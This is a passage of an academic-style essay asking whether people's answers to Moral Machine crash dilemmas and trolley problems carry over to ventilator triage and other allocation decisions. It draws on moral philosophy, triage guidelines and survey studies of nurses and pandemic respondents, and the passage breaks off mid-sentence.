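# Whether forced-choice crash dilemmas transfer to resource allocation by AI systems

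## What crash dilemmas measure and what allocation decides

A crash dilemma is a hypothetical case in which a vehicle will kill one of two parties and the respondent chooses which. Researchers use these cases to study how people want self-driving cars to behave in unavoidable accidents. An allocation decision determines who receives a scarce good, such as a ventilator, a donor organ or an early dose of vaccine. In both kinds of choice, one person may die so that another can live, and software can make or shape the decision.

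The best-known collection of answers to crash dilemmas comes from the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Their opening claim, that machines now distribute benefits as well as any harm they cannot prevent, extends well beyond cars. They also offered the three strongest preferences in their data as building blocks for machine ethics, but said policymakers need not adopt them. A ventilator is a benefit that somebody has to assign, and whether the crash answers carry over to it depends on what they record and what a hospital has to decide.

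### One screen and one ventilator

Awad and colleagues reproduce a screen showing a driverless car whose brakes have just failed. If the car stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor reads the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicks on one of two pictures. Visitors can press a button to read a description of the characters. After a short animation, the next scenario appears.

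A ventilator decision takes longer and involves more people. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) set out a procedure for a severe influenza pandemic. The doctor at the bedside examines the patient but does not decide who gets a ventilator. A triage officer or committee makes that decision from clinical data, without meeting the patient (triage is the ranking of patients when a hospital cannot treat them all). The officer or committee first rules out patients who would die immediately or almost immediately even with aggressive treatment, then estimates the others' risk of dying during the present illness, ignoring how long they might live afterwards.

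For adults, this estimate rests on the SOFA score, which grades how many organs are failing and how badly. *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (Han and Koch, 2020) describes how scores are converted to colours. At the first assessment, a score of 8 to 11 is yellow, which gives intermediate access. Lower scores are red, which gives the highest access, for patients who will probably recover with a ventilator and probably not without one. Blue patients have a high risk of death and receive other treatment or palliative care, and green patients do not need a ventilator. The officer reassesses patients after 48 hours, after 120 hours and every 48 hours after that. A patient who has not improved can lose the ventilator to a new patient.

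If several red patients have equal or nearly equal odds, the officer draws lots, but may choose a child when children and adults are waiting together. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law allowed that exception because of a strong public preference for saving children. It refused to count old age against anyone, reasoning that this would discriminate and that a patient's health already reflects age.

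If the six people from the crash screen all arrived at that hospital with influenza, the officer would learn how well their organs were working and would not consider that three of them had once crossed on red. The boy's age could help him only if his odds of survival matched those of the others. The ages of the three elderly people would matter only to the extent that age had affected their physical condition.

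### How the Moral Machine turns clicks into numbers

The format descends from the trolley cases, the best-known sacrificial dilemmas, in which saving some people requires letting or making others die. In the Switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the Footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man into its path. In the Loop case, the side track leads back to the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one worker there. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, found that on average 81% of respondents supported the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, with the same ordering in every country. All three cases weigh five lives against one, but they differ in whether the death is a side effect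 or a means, and in whether the agent has to use physical force on the victim.

Crash dilemmas all involve a vehicle but vary the people at risk. On the Moral Machine website, each party has one to five characters from a cast of 20, including a baby in a stroller, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The site varies nine features. Six describe the characters: species, number, age, sex, physical fitness and social status. The other three describe the accident: whether sparing a party requires the car to swerve, whether the party is inside the car or on the road, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. A session has 13 dilemmas. The site draws 12 of them, two for each character feature, from about 26 million possibilities, and generates the other entirely at random. The two parties are equal in number in ten of the 13, so most of a session concerns who should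 die rather than how many.

The task is a forced choice, so visitors cannot treat the parties equally, draw lots or abstain, and critics have objected to the lack of these options. The visitors were also self-selected. About 70% were male, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census figures for age, sex, income and education, and only the preference for sparing pedestrians changed much. This is reassuring about those four traits, but it cannot show that visitors think like people with the same traits who did not visit the site, as the researchers acknowledge in more general terms.

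Their measure of a feature's influence is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the average change in a party's probability of being spared when one feature of that party changes and the others vary at random. For age it reads:

AMCE(young against old) = Σᵣ P(r) × [P(spared | young, r) − P(spared | old, r)]

Here r is one combination of the other features and P(r) is its weight. In an invented example, visitors judge 200 dilemmas, each with a young party against an old one, and the young party stands in the car's path in half of them.

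| Who is in the car's path | Dilemmas | Young party spared | Old party spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young party | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Old party | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 50 |

Among parties in the car's path, visitors spare the young 70% of the time and the old 20%, a difference of 0.50. Among parties out of its path, the rates are 80% and 30%, again a difference of 0.50, so the average is also 0.50. Because position varies independently of age, subtracting the overall rates gives the same result: 150/200 − 50/200 = 0.50. The table also gives an effect for inaction. The car stays on course in 30 + 80 = 110 of the 200 dilemmas and swerves in 90, so the effect is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

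In the real data, the age effect was 0.49 and the inaction effect was 0.06. Exactly one party survives each dilemma, so these average marginal component effects (AMCEs) equal 2p − 1, where p is the share of dilemmas in which the favoured party survives. The younger party therefore survived in roughly three out of four dilemmas, and the party spared by inaction survived in 53%.

An AMCE is a poor basis for a fixed exchange rate between lives, because it does not record how strongly people felt about their choices and its size depends on which pairings the site shows. One visitor may use age only to break ties and another may be willing to sacrifice ten pensioners for one child, yet both will choose to save the child when the numbers are equal. In the main data, the younger party always faced an older one and women always faced men. Awad and colleagues expected that adding pairings of like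 against like, with equal weight, would halve the effects of five character features and increase the effects of inaction, legality and being inside or outside the car.

The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, for more lives over fewer and for the young over the old. Preferences for lawful pedestrians, for high social status and for physical fitness came next. The preferences for women over men, for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. In dilemmas that paired single characters at random, visitors spared a girl 15 percentage points more often than an adult, and they spared criminals less often than dogs. Dividing the visitors by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion did not reverse any preference. Countries differed more in degree. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger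 in a cluster of mostly Latin American countries and places with French influence.

Even for cars, these answers conflict with a rule that a German ethics commission on automated driving proposed in 2017, which would prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues point out this conflict themselves.

### The principles behind allocation

Philosophers and doctors usually use a short list of principles to debate who should get scarce treatments. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) gives a standard version. Saving the most lives counts every survivor equally. Saving the most life-years counts the time each survivor can expect to gain, so it depends on prognosis. Priority to the worst off favours either the sickest patients or the youngest, who have had the least life so far. Equal chances uses a lottery,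 while first come, first served treats patients in the order they arrive. Usefulness to others favours people whose survival will help save more people, such as workers who make vaccine, or rewards past sacrifices, such as organ donation.

The principles conflict even in a simple case. Persad and colleagues imagine a choice between saving one 20-year-old, who would live another 60 years, and three 70-year-olds, who would each live another ten. Saving the most lives favours the three, while saving the most life-years (60 against 30) or giving priority to the youngest favours the 20-year-old. Persad and colleagues conclude that a fair system has to combine several principles because none is sufficient alone. They would exclude first come, first served because queues favour people with wealth and connections. They would also exclude sickest first because current illness is an arbitrary basis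 for allocation when the shortage will last. The second exclusion is contentious. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* describes treating the sickest first as consistent with the Hippocratic Oath and human dignity.

A system that combines allocation principles needs a weight for each, and AMCEs could supply at most a few of them because crash dilemmas test only some of the principles. The number of characters corresponds to saving the most lives. Age corresponds to two principles, since sparing a girl instead of an old woman favours the person who has had less life and also saves more life-years, and we can't tell from a visitor's click which reason led to it. A doctor on the crossing might correspond to usefulness. Prognosis, waiting time and the lottery have no counterpart in the dilemmas, although New York's procedure relies mainly on prognosis.

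### Where the two kinds of case differ

The situations also differ in how much the decision-maker knows. In the Moral Machine, a skull marks each character who will die, and nobody can mistake a child for an adult. Awad and colleagues conceded that this certainty was technologically unrealistic but defended it as necessary to keep the project manageable. A triage officer doesn't know at first whether a yellow patient will survive on the ventilator, but may find out through the repeated checks.

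The cause of death differs too. The car kills whoever dies, whether it swerves or stays, while a patient who goes without a ventilator dies of influenza. Anyone who thinks that killing is worse than failing to save has a reason to answer the two questions differently. Withdrawing a ventilator that a patient is already using is hard to classify as either killing or failing to save, and *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* notes that taking intensive care from one patient to give it to another with better prospects is unlawful in some European countries.

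A visitor to the website judges one accident, whereas a triage rule applies repeatedly to people who can learn of it and change what they do. Han and Koch give the example of patients who depend permanently on a ventilator. The New York procedure covers them only when they arrive at an acute care hospital, which may deter them from going when they need to. Crash dilemmas never show respondents this kind of harm. A car maker's rule would also apply repeatedly, so the difference here is in what the respondent sees.

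The crash screen also labels its characters by type, so the visitor knows that one is an executive and another is homeless, but little else. New York's officer sees organ scores, and Han and Koch list race, socio-economic status, ability to pay and standing in the community among the facts that must never count. Planners who distribute a vaccine often cannot know which individuals their decision will save. The visitor has only two options, while the officer faces a whole pool of patients and can draw lots, offer another form of oxygen or reassess a patient when more machines arrive.

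Some of these differences are not specific to medicine. A questionnaire can describe two ventilator patients by age and criminal record and require respondents to choose between them. This is most of the crash format, so if the results resemble those of the Moral Machine, the format may be part of the reason.

### Three senses of transfer

The claim that crash answers transfer to allocation can mean different things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

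Crash dilemmas transfer at the person level if a person's answers to them help predict that person's answers to allocation questions. Oftedal, Ravn and Dahl (2020) ran a related test in *No Correlation Between Ethical Judgment in Trolley Dilemmas and Vaccine Scenarios*. They gave 124 Norwegian nurses in specialist training the three trolley cases and three proposals to test a possibly dangerous vaccine on volunteers, then counted each nurse's yes answers to each set. The correlation between the two counts was 0.098, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.089 to 0.285. On average, the nurses accepted 2.29 of the three trolley sacrifices and 0.62 of the three vaccine trials.

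The result counts against person-level transfer, though less heavily than the title suggests, because approving a vaccine trial differs from sharing out doses and counts based on three questions are noisy. Their reliabilities were 0.60 and 0.55. The usual correction for such noise (dividing by the square root of their product) raises the estimate to about 0.17 and the top of the interval to about 0.50, so a moderate link remains possible. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* reports one, finding that people who supported utilitarian choices in trolley and similar cases also differed predictably from others in how they judged moral problems of the pandemic.

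Population-level transfer holds if a population gives a feature such as age similar weight in both kinds of case. It does not require person-level transfer. Suppose 75% of people favour the young in crashes and 75% favour the young for ventilators. The averages match even if people's answers in one case are unrelated to their answers in the other, though only about 56% would then favour the young both times. Conversely, if everyone became more cautious in medical cases by the same amount, the average would change but people's positions relative to one another would not.

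Ohio State University's *How people would choose who gets scarce COVID-19 treatment* (2020) reports this kind of population-level evidence. In April 2020, Yunhui Huang and three colleagues asked 5,175 people in 11 countries which of two COVID-19 patients should get the only ventilator in each of 15 scenarios. The patients differed in ten characteristics. Age and probability of survival together accounted for about half of the decisions, and respondents in collectivist cultures favoured the young less, as in the Moral Machine. The two studies do agree on age, but this one also used a forced choice between two characters defined by their traits. The Moral Machine never varied probability of survival, the other leading characteristic.

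Endorsement as a rule requires more than a matching preference, because people must accept a preference shown in single cases as a standing rule for an institution or a machine. In *Polarized Citizen Preferences for the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, Awad, Bago and colleagues (2022) asked about rules directly instead of presenting pairs of patients. Respondents used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate a lottery, first come, first served, and five criteria for assigning ventilators (prognosis, age, quality of life, and past and future contribution as a health worker). In representative samples of 1,000 people each from Brazil, France, Japan and the United States, the largest group (23% to 35%) rated none of the five criteria above both the lottery and the queue. The next largest (12% to 23%) rated all five above both.

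The queue drew most of that resistance, with average ratings of 50 to 66, against 13 to 19 for the lottery. Awad and colleagues put the same questions to 7,599 visitors to the Moral Machine website in 20 countries and found that the same two groups were the largest in every country. These visitors may not have been the same people who judged the crashes, and they were asked about ventilators instead of cars, so the contrast cannot isolate the effect of asking about a rule. Still, many visitors to the site did not want hospitals to rank patients by age at all, even though responses collected there showed a three-to-one preference for the young in single accidents.

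## Reasons to expect transfer and reasons to doubt it

Some writers on medicine take the relevance of sacrificial dilemmas for granted. Andrade (2019), in *Medical ethics and the trolley Problem*, reasons that physicians routinely make decisions about life and death, so the trolley problem should matter a great deal in medical ethics. Written out in full, an argument for transfer from crashes to hospitals has two premises and a conclusion:

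1. Crash dilemmas and allocation decisions both trade some people's lives against other people's.
2. People judge such trades by stable principles, which they apply wherever the trade comes up.
3. Therefore, people's answers to crash dilemmas show how they would judge allocation decisions.

The conclusion follows only if the trades are of the same kind. If a car hits one person instead of five, or a doctor gives a scarce drug to five patients instead of one, five people live and one dies. Many philosophers think this is not enough to make the choices alike.

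### Killing and failing to save

The trolley case comes from a paper on this issue, Foot's (1967) *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can either stay on a track with five workers or steer onto a track with one. She compared him with a judge who could stop rioters from killing five hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both would sacrifice one person to save five, yet most people approve of the steering and are appalled by the execution.

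Foot's explanation is that negative duties (not to injure people) are generally stricter than positive duties (to help them). The driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure someone in order to help others, and the driver's case does not justify that.

Foot also used medical examples. In one, a doctor is about to give a patient a massive dose of a scarce drug when five others arrive, each of whom needs only a fifth of it. Foot thought the doctor should save the five, because he is choosing whom to aid. But she thought doctors may not kill someone to make a life-saving serum from the body. She also thought they may not save five patients by manufacturing a gas if the process releases lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room, even though that death would be a side effect and of no use to anyone.

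A crash dilemma, like the choice Foot's driver faces, is about whom to harm, while withholding a ventilator, like the choice in her drug case, is about whom to aid. Foot recommends saving the larger number in both cases. Her distinction between harming and failing to aid gives a reason to expect different answers about numbers only when one option is to harm someone and the other is merely to let people die.

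Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, thought that the difference between killing and letting die does not settle whether someone may kill one person to save five. In her Switch case, the trolley driver has fainted, and a passer-by can kill one person by throwing the switch or let five die by doing nothing. Thomson judged that the passer-by may throw it, so killing one cannot always be worse than letting five die. (She later changed her mind about this case.) But a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to supply organs to five patients. Thomson then supposed that the five need organs because the surgeon carelessly gave them the wrong drug. If they die, he will have killed them, but he still may not operate. A conscious driver would be choosing between two things to do now, while part of what the surgeon did to the five is already in the past. Thomson asked why that difference should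 matter so much.

Her example makes a car manufacturer's role hard to classify. Its faulty brakes may have endangered the pedestrians before the software selected a course, and its engineers wrote the steering rule long before anyone reached the crossing. The comparison with Foot's driver works best for a visitor who considers only the car and the seconds before the crash.

Withdrawing a ventilator is harder still. Foot distinguished between allowing something to happen by not preventing it, as when someone leaves a leaking tap running, and allowing it by removing an obstacle, as when someone pulls out a plug and lets the water flow. Withholding a ventilator is the first kind, but withdrawing one looks more like the second, which Foot set aside. One of her examples does suggest leniency toward withdrawal. She thought a hospital could not spare a whole ward's resources for one dangerously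 ill person when ambulances bring in the victims of a multiple crash, and this may mean taking care away from someone who is already receiving it.

An intruder who switched off a patient's ventilator would plainly be killing the patient, so whether a triage officer who does the same is also killing seems to depend on who has a right to the machine. If the hospital keeps that right, it reclaims the ventilator by ending its aid to one patient in order to help another. If patients acquire a claim to the ventilator keeping them alive, reclaiming it injures one person to help another, and the triage officer is closer to Foot's judge than to her driver. No crash dilemma on the Moral Machine website raises this question.

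### Whether the larger number should win

Even when a choice is clearly between helping one group and helping another, some philosophers deny that the number of people helped settles it. The best-known denial is John Taurek's 1977 essay *Should the Numbers Count?* In its main example, as described in Lawlor's *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* (2006), David needs the whole supply of a drug to survive and five other people need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, because he thought giving everyone an equal chance best showed equal concern for each person. He was not persuaded that five deaths are worse than one, and asked for whom they would be worse, since each of the six stood to lose only one life. Sanders points out that the coin represents any procedure that acknowledges each person's equal potential loss, and that the same reasoning would give one person a fifty-fifty chance against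 ten billion.

In *Who is Wronged?*, Anscombe (1967) had already objected to Foot's treatment of the drug. She thought the doctor could give the whole dose to the single patient without wronging the five. None of the five can say the doctor owed them the drug, and it has not been wasted. Their greater number is a good reason to help them, but a doctor who acts for another reason does not act badly unless the choice shows contempt for those left out. She applied the same reasoning to care already under way. If three people have to operate the machine that keeps one patient alive, they may stay with it or leave to save several others.

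This argument is much less plausible for a crash. A driver who steers into five people kills each of them, and each can complain of being killed. A person could therefore consistently hold that a car must hit the smaller group but that a hospital may help either group. Some visitors to the Moral Machine who preferred to save more lives may have been expressing a duty that they would not impose on a hospital. Thomson likewise noted that Taurek was writing about whom to save, not about harming one person to avoid harming five, although she suspected that he would toss a coin in the trolley case too.

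*A Defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases* lists the three most common responses to Taurek's problem: saving the greater number, holding a lottery with equal chances, and holding a weighted lottery. A weighted lottery might give the five a chance of 5/6 and David 1/6. *Absolute fairness and weighted lotteries* (2024) explains the appeal of a lottery like this as a combination of fairness between people's claims and concern for how many claims the rescuer satisfies. The cost of each procedure is easy to work out in David's case:

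| Procedure | Chance for the five | Chance for David | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Weighted lottery | 5/6 | 1/6 | 4.33 |
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |

Lawlor argues that numbers count, but that a coin toss also has moral value, which can outweigh a small difference in numbers. With a million people on one side and a million and one on the other, tossing a coin saves half a life less on average than choosing the larger group, but it gives everyone a chance of being saved.

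The argument about lotteries matters most for Moral Machine dilemmas with the same number of people on each side, which are most of them. *From Choice to Chance?* considers two castaways, or two patients who need the only donor organ, and reports that many authors think the rescuer must hold a lottery. Nothing else distinguishes the two people in these cases, whereas the website's characters differ in age, sex or status. But anyone who thinks these differences should not count has the same reason to want a lottery, which a forced choice rules out. A visitor who chose the younger party may have no objection to New York's practice of drawing lots among adults with similar odds.

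### What answers to sacrificial dilemmas measure

The other premise is that people judge these trades by stable principles. Psychologists have often taken the principle to be utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally. If people who would sacrifice one person to save five were utilitarians, they should also want hospitals to do the most good with their ventilators.

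Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that approving of sacrificing one person to save several is usually not a utilitarian judgment. Ordinary morality already gives weight to numbers and allows an emergency to override some rules against harm (medical triage is one of Kahane's examples). A person can approve of killing one to save five on those grounds alone. A utilitarian would also have to kill fifty people to save fifty-one, which hardly anyone would accept. Utilitarianism also requires the sacrifice, while most people who approve of the sacrifice seem to think it is only permissible.

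Kahane and colleagues compared people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas with measures of impartial concern, including willingness to give money to people in need in poor countries, rejection of the idea that family and compatriots come first, and identification with humanity as a whole. People who accepted more sacrifices did not show more impartial concern than others, and sometimes showed less. Other researchers had found that answers to the dilemmas change when the victims are compatriots instead of foreigners, or relatives instead of strangers.

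Kahane and colleagues later developed this into a two-dimensional account. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm some people for a greater good. Impartial beneficence is the willingness to promote everyone's good equally, including that of distant strangers. A person can be high in one and low in the other. Ranking patients by their organ scores mostly calls for impartiality, since the officer must ignore whether a patient is a neighbour or a stranger. Withdrawing a ventilator may also call for a willingness to harm. If so, trolley answers could help predict who would accept withdrawal but be of little use in predicting whom they would put first in the queue.

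Kahane's criticism applies less directly to the Moral Machine than to the trolley cases. Somebody dies on either course, so visitors do not have to decide whether to harm anyone, and they gave little weight to whether the car swerved. But Kahane also asks whether moral considerations carry the same weight in every context, an open question that applies to crashes as much as to trolleys. People might believe that age and numbers matter in every setting and still give age less weight when a hospital is deciding. Their crash answers would then be a bad guide to allocation, even though their principles were stable in one sense.

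### Missing realism

Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, had a different worry, that people may not think about trolley cases as they think about other moral problems. They distinguished three kinds of realism, including experimental and mundane realism. A study has experimental realism if its participants take it seriously. In a survey of undergraduates, 63% said they laughed at least a little at Footbridge, and 33% at the version with a switch. A study has mundane realism if its events resemble those of everyday life, and participants rated the trolley cases as much less realistic than short scenarios about abortion and gay marriage.

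A study has psychological realism if it triggers the same mental processes as the situations it represents. Other research had found that people with strong moral convictions feel uncomfortable with those who disagree. Bauman and colleagues looked for this reaction to the trolley cases and found it only among the minority of participants who considered the cases fairly realistic. Removing sceptics from a study is also difficult. In two earlier experiments by Joshua Greene and colleagues, doubts about whether the sacrifice would work still influenced choices after the researchers excluded participants who could not take the story seriously.

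These findings are about trolleys. A brake failure at a pedestrian crossing is probably less comic than a man falling off a bridge, but it is still remote from most people's experience. Bauman and colleagues wanted researchers to keep the trade-offs in these dilemmas and change the settings, and they suggested the allocation of scarce medical resources as one of the better settings. Their advice makes sense only if the setting can change the answers, which is a reason to ask about allocating ventilators directly.

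### Dilemmas as probes

Unrealistic cases can be useful, as Kahane acknowledges, because they can separate considerations that real situations mix together. In a hospital, older patients often have worse odds of surviving, so a doctor who favours the young may only be responding to prognosis. In the crash dilemmas, everyone the car spares survives, so a preference for the young cannot be a preference for better odds, though it may still be a preference for more years of life.

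Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, describe a related defence. A single answer to a strange case may mean little, but if large populations respond differently to two nearly identical cases, the difference between the cases must matter to them. An average marginal component effect (AMCE) is a contrast of this sort. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair think this defence could in principle cover the Moral Machine, perhaps after minor changes to its design, but they leave open whether it succeeds for thought experiments in general.

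Such a contrast shows how much a feature matters among crashes. In a hypothetical example, making a party young instead of old might raise its chance of being chosen by 50 percentage points in crashes, but by 10 points among ventilator patients with equal organ scores. Both studies could isolate age correctly and still get these different results, because the effect of age depends on the setting, which statisticians call an interaction. A study confined to crashes cannot detect an interaction with the setting, however many answers it collects.

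### Ordinary driving as allocation

*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) defends crash dilemmas in a way that brings them much closer to allocation. A car may never have to choose between two particular victims, but small design choices affect who gets hurt over millions of journeys. A bull bar, for instance, is a metal frame that protects the front of a vehicle but can make a collision worse for a pedestrian. Software can shift risk in a similar way. In an example from *The ethics of autonomous driving* (Horasis), a car could drive closer to a single cyclist to lower the risk of hitting another car with four people in it.

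Suppose, with invented figures, that the new position raises the cyclist's risk of death from 2 to 3 in ten million encounters and lowers the risk of a collision that kills all four occupants from 2 to 1.5 in ten million. Over a billion encounters, cyclist deaths rise from 200 to 300 and occupant deaths fall from 800 to 600. The manufacturer has saved 100 lives on balance and moved some of the danger onto cyclists, without choosing a particular victim. A ventilator rule also changes many people's chances of survival before anyone knows which of them will fall ill.

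Once driving looks like this, the distribution of risk matters as well as the total number of deaths. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that manufacturers must distribute risk fairly and may not systematically put the occupants of their own cars ahead of people in other vehicles. Consumers may not welcome the restriction. The chapter cites a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which most people preferred to buy a car that would put its occupants first.

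The argument shows that driving is an allocation problem, but a manufacturer distributes the danger of its own product, whereas a hospital distributes protection against a disease it did not cause. Anyone persuaded by Foot can apply her distinction to adding to a risk and failing to reduce one. The Moral Machine's data also fit this problem poorly, because visitors chose between certain deaths and never said how much extra risk to a cyclist they would accept for a given reduction in risk to someone else. Their answers might also differ when nobody knows who the victims will be.

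### From preferences to policy

Even if crash answers predicted what people want from hospitals, policymakers would still need a reason to act on them. The philosopher John Harris found no such reason in a 2020 article that Paulo and colleagues discuss at length. He compared the Moral Machine project to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they prefer. In his view, public morality develops over a long time through history, literature and personal experience, and quick choices in something like a computer game do not express it. He also thought it naive to assume that a car may lawfully kill innocent people out of necessity, because an English court in 1884 refused to excuse two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten their cabin boy to survive.

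Paulo and colleagues reply that existing law cannot settle what the law ought to be, and that legislators may consult public preferences as long as they respect constitutional rights. They add that research has not found philosophers' moral intuitions to be more reliable than other people's. But they are wary of votes in which a majority turns against an identifiable minority, as when a population that is 70% elderly votes on whether to save the old or the young. The Moral Machine has the same problem with the ages reversed, since its visitors were mostly young and favoured the young.

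Harris objects to using people's answers to crash dilemmas as a justification by themselves. The objection applies equally to a poll about ventilators, so it gives no reason to expect the two sets of answers to differ. New York's guidelines gave public opinion a much smaller role, as a tie-breaker in favour of children.

### Whether the question needs data

In a commentary on the study of Norwegian nurses, Heidi Matisonn doubted that the study was needed. *Do we need empirical research on the use of trolley dilemmas* (Oftedal, Ravn and Dahl, 2020) reports her view that philosophers did not design trolley cases to predict judgments elsewhere, and that vaccine trials differ so much from those cases that the lack of a correlation was obvious in advance.

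Oftedal and colleagues largely agreed with her about the differences but pointed out that medical ethicists use trolley cases anyway. Published papers apply them to vaccine trials, sham surgery and challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. A correlation was also plausible beforehand. Earlier studies had found that trolley answers corresponded to judgments about losing money and several other kinds of harm, and a vaccine trial, like a trolley case, exposes a few people to danger for the benefit of many. The researchers expected each person's answers to the two to be somewhat correlated, but not identical.

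Their argument is stronger. Matisonn could list differences between the cases by reasoning alone, but she could not tell from the list which differences nurses respond to, or how strongly. The same is true of crashes and ventilators. Foot's distinction may give people a good reason to judge the two differently, but they may still favour the young by the same margin in both.

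## Experiments that set accident cases beside medical ones

The cleanest test of transfer would give the same people two sets of dilemmas, one in which a car kills one of two parties and one in which a hospital has one ventilator for two patients. The parties would differ in the same ways in both sets, the response options would be the same, and half the respondents would see the crashes first. Researchers could then check whether age or numbers matter as much in both settings (population-level transfer) and whether the people who favour the young most strongly in crashes also do so in hospitals (person-level transfer). The closest existing experiments have only parts of this design, mostly because the researchers were studying other questions.

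### Nurses and vaccine trials

Oftedal and colleagues asked the same Norwegian nurses about both accident and medical cases, so their survey tests whether each nurse's answers to one kind carry over to the other. The medical questions concern a vaccine against Alobe, a fictional disease that sometimes breaks out in a fictional African country. Vaccinating everyone around an outbreak could save thousands of lives, but the vaccine causes fatal heart failure in 3% of laboratory mice, and the authorities want proof that it is safe. A research group therefore plans to test it on 1,000 consenting adults, who will probably gain nothing from it, and to stop if anyone dies. In the first version, people volunteer because their culture values taking risks for others. In the second, they also receive a malaria vaccine that does them more good than the trial is likely to do them harm. In the third, they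 receive two years' salary.

More than 90% of the nurses would flip the switch to divert the trolley, and 49% would push the man off the bridge. Of the three trials, only 24% thought the first was justified, 23% the second and 14% the third. Oftedal and colleagues found this odd because the volunteers consent and face a small risk, while the man on the bridge does not consent and is certain to die.

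A nurse might reject all three trials because they seem to exploit poor people, and still hold any view about who should be vaccinated first when doses are short. The survey therefore tests whether answers to trolley problems predict views on research ethics, which are quite different from views on allocation.

The correlation of 0.098 comes from the 113 nurses who answered every question. Both scores fall short of the reliability of 0.70 that researchers usually want. Correcting for this noise raises the correlation to about 0.17, with an interval from about −0.15 to 0.50. The underlying attitudes could therefore be uncorrelated, or they could have a correlation of nearly 0.5, in which case one would account for about a quarter of the variation in the other. A very close link is unlikely, though the interval slightly understates the uncertainty because the correction treats the two estimated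 reliabilities as exact. The answers also bunched at the ends of the scales, with 48% of the nurses accepting all three trolley sacrifices and 59% rejecting all three trials, which left less variation in which to detect a correlation.

The uncorrected figure is the relevant one for anyone who has only the answers. It implies that nurses' three trolley answers explain about 1% of the variation in their vaccine scores, however closely the underlying attitudes might be related.

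Dahl and Oftedal had earlier put the same six questions to 75 members and staff of ethics committees. Pooling the two groups gave 181 complete cases and a correlation of 0.070, with an interval from −0.077 to 0.217. Correcting for measurement error with the nurses' reliabilities raises the top of that interval to about 0.38, though the right correction is slightly smaller because the committee members' scales were somewhat more reliable. The extra cases made a moderate link less likely but did not rule it out.

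Oftedal and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have no general leaning towards or away from sacrifice that carries over from one case to the other, or they may have one that the details of the vaccine trials outweigh. They suggest adding detail to the dilemmas step by step to find where a correlation disappears. This would also be a good way to study ventilator allocation.

### A trolley case and five pandemic cases

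*Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, a much larger survey by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, included a real allocation question. It covered 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries, 94% of them in Argentina, and another 1,300 in the United States. Participants judged a trolley case, with either a switch or a push, and five pandemic cases on sliders from "completely wrong" to "completely right". In one of the pandemic cases, an ethics committee decides to give ventilators to people under 30 first, even when their chances of recovery are no better than those of older patients, instead of treating patients in order of arrival.

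Navajas and colleagues connect the trolley answers to the ventilator answers through the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, and their main text does not correlate the two sets of answers directly. The scale is a nine-item questionnaire that measures two dimensions distinguished by Kahane and colleagues, instrumental harm and impartial beneficence. In the Latin American sample, people who were more tolerant of instrumental harm were more likely to accept the trolley sacrifice, with a correlation of 0.26 for the switch and 0.39 for the push. The correlations for impartial beneficence were weaker, at 0.11 and 0.10.

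Answers to the pandemic dilemmas varied along two main dimensions. People who scored high on the first put public health ahead of privacy, business and loyalty to a friend, younger patients ahead of older ones, and vaccine development ahead of the welfare of laboratory animals. People who scored high on the second also put public health first in those three cases, but they rejected priority for the young and wanted the animals protected. Tolerance of instrumental harm correlated with the first dimension, and impartial beneficence with the second. Both correlations held up in the American sample, at 0.20 and 0.39 respectively.

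Two correlations of this size are very weak evidence that people who accept trolley sacrifices also want ventilators to go to the young. If tolerance of harm were the only thing connecting the trolley answers to the first line of pandemic answers, the correlation between them would be roughly the product of the two links. That product is 0.08, using 0.39 from the Latin American push case and 0.20 from the American sample. Oftedal and colleagues found about the same value among nurses and reported it as no correlation. The two surveys may not disagree, because a correlation that small would be easy to detect among 15,000 people but nearly impossible to detect among 113.

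The ventilator question also differs from the trolley question in that it concerns a policy for all future patients rather than a single act. A person could approve of the act and still oppose the policy, which would weaken the link between answers to the two questions even if the medical setting made no difference.

### Oxygen tanks and fire engines

Kneer and Hannikainen (2021), in *Trolleys, Triage and Covid-19*, matched their cases more closely. In their third study, 487 Americans each judged one dilemma about coronavirus patients and another about house fires. For some participants, help was still on its way to one person, and someone could redirect it to save a larger number. An oxygen tank bound for one patient could go to a hospital with five, or a fire engine bound for a small fire could go to a bigger one. For the others, help had already begun, and saving the larger number meant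 disconnecting a patient's oxygen or calling a fire crew away from a burning house.

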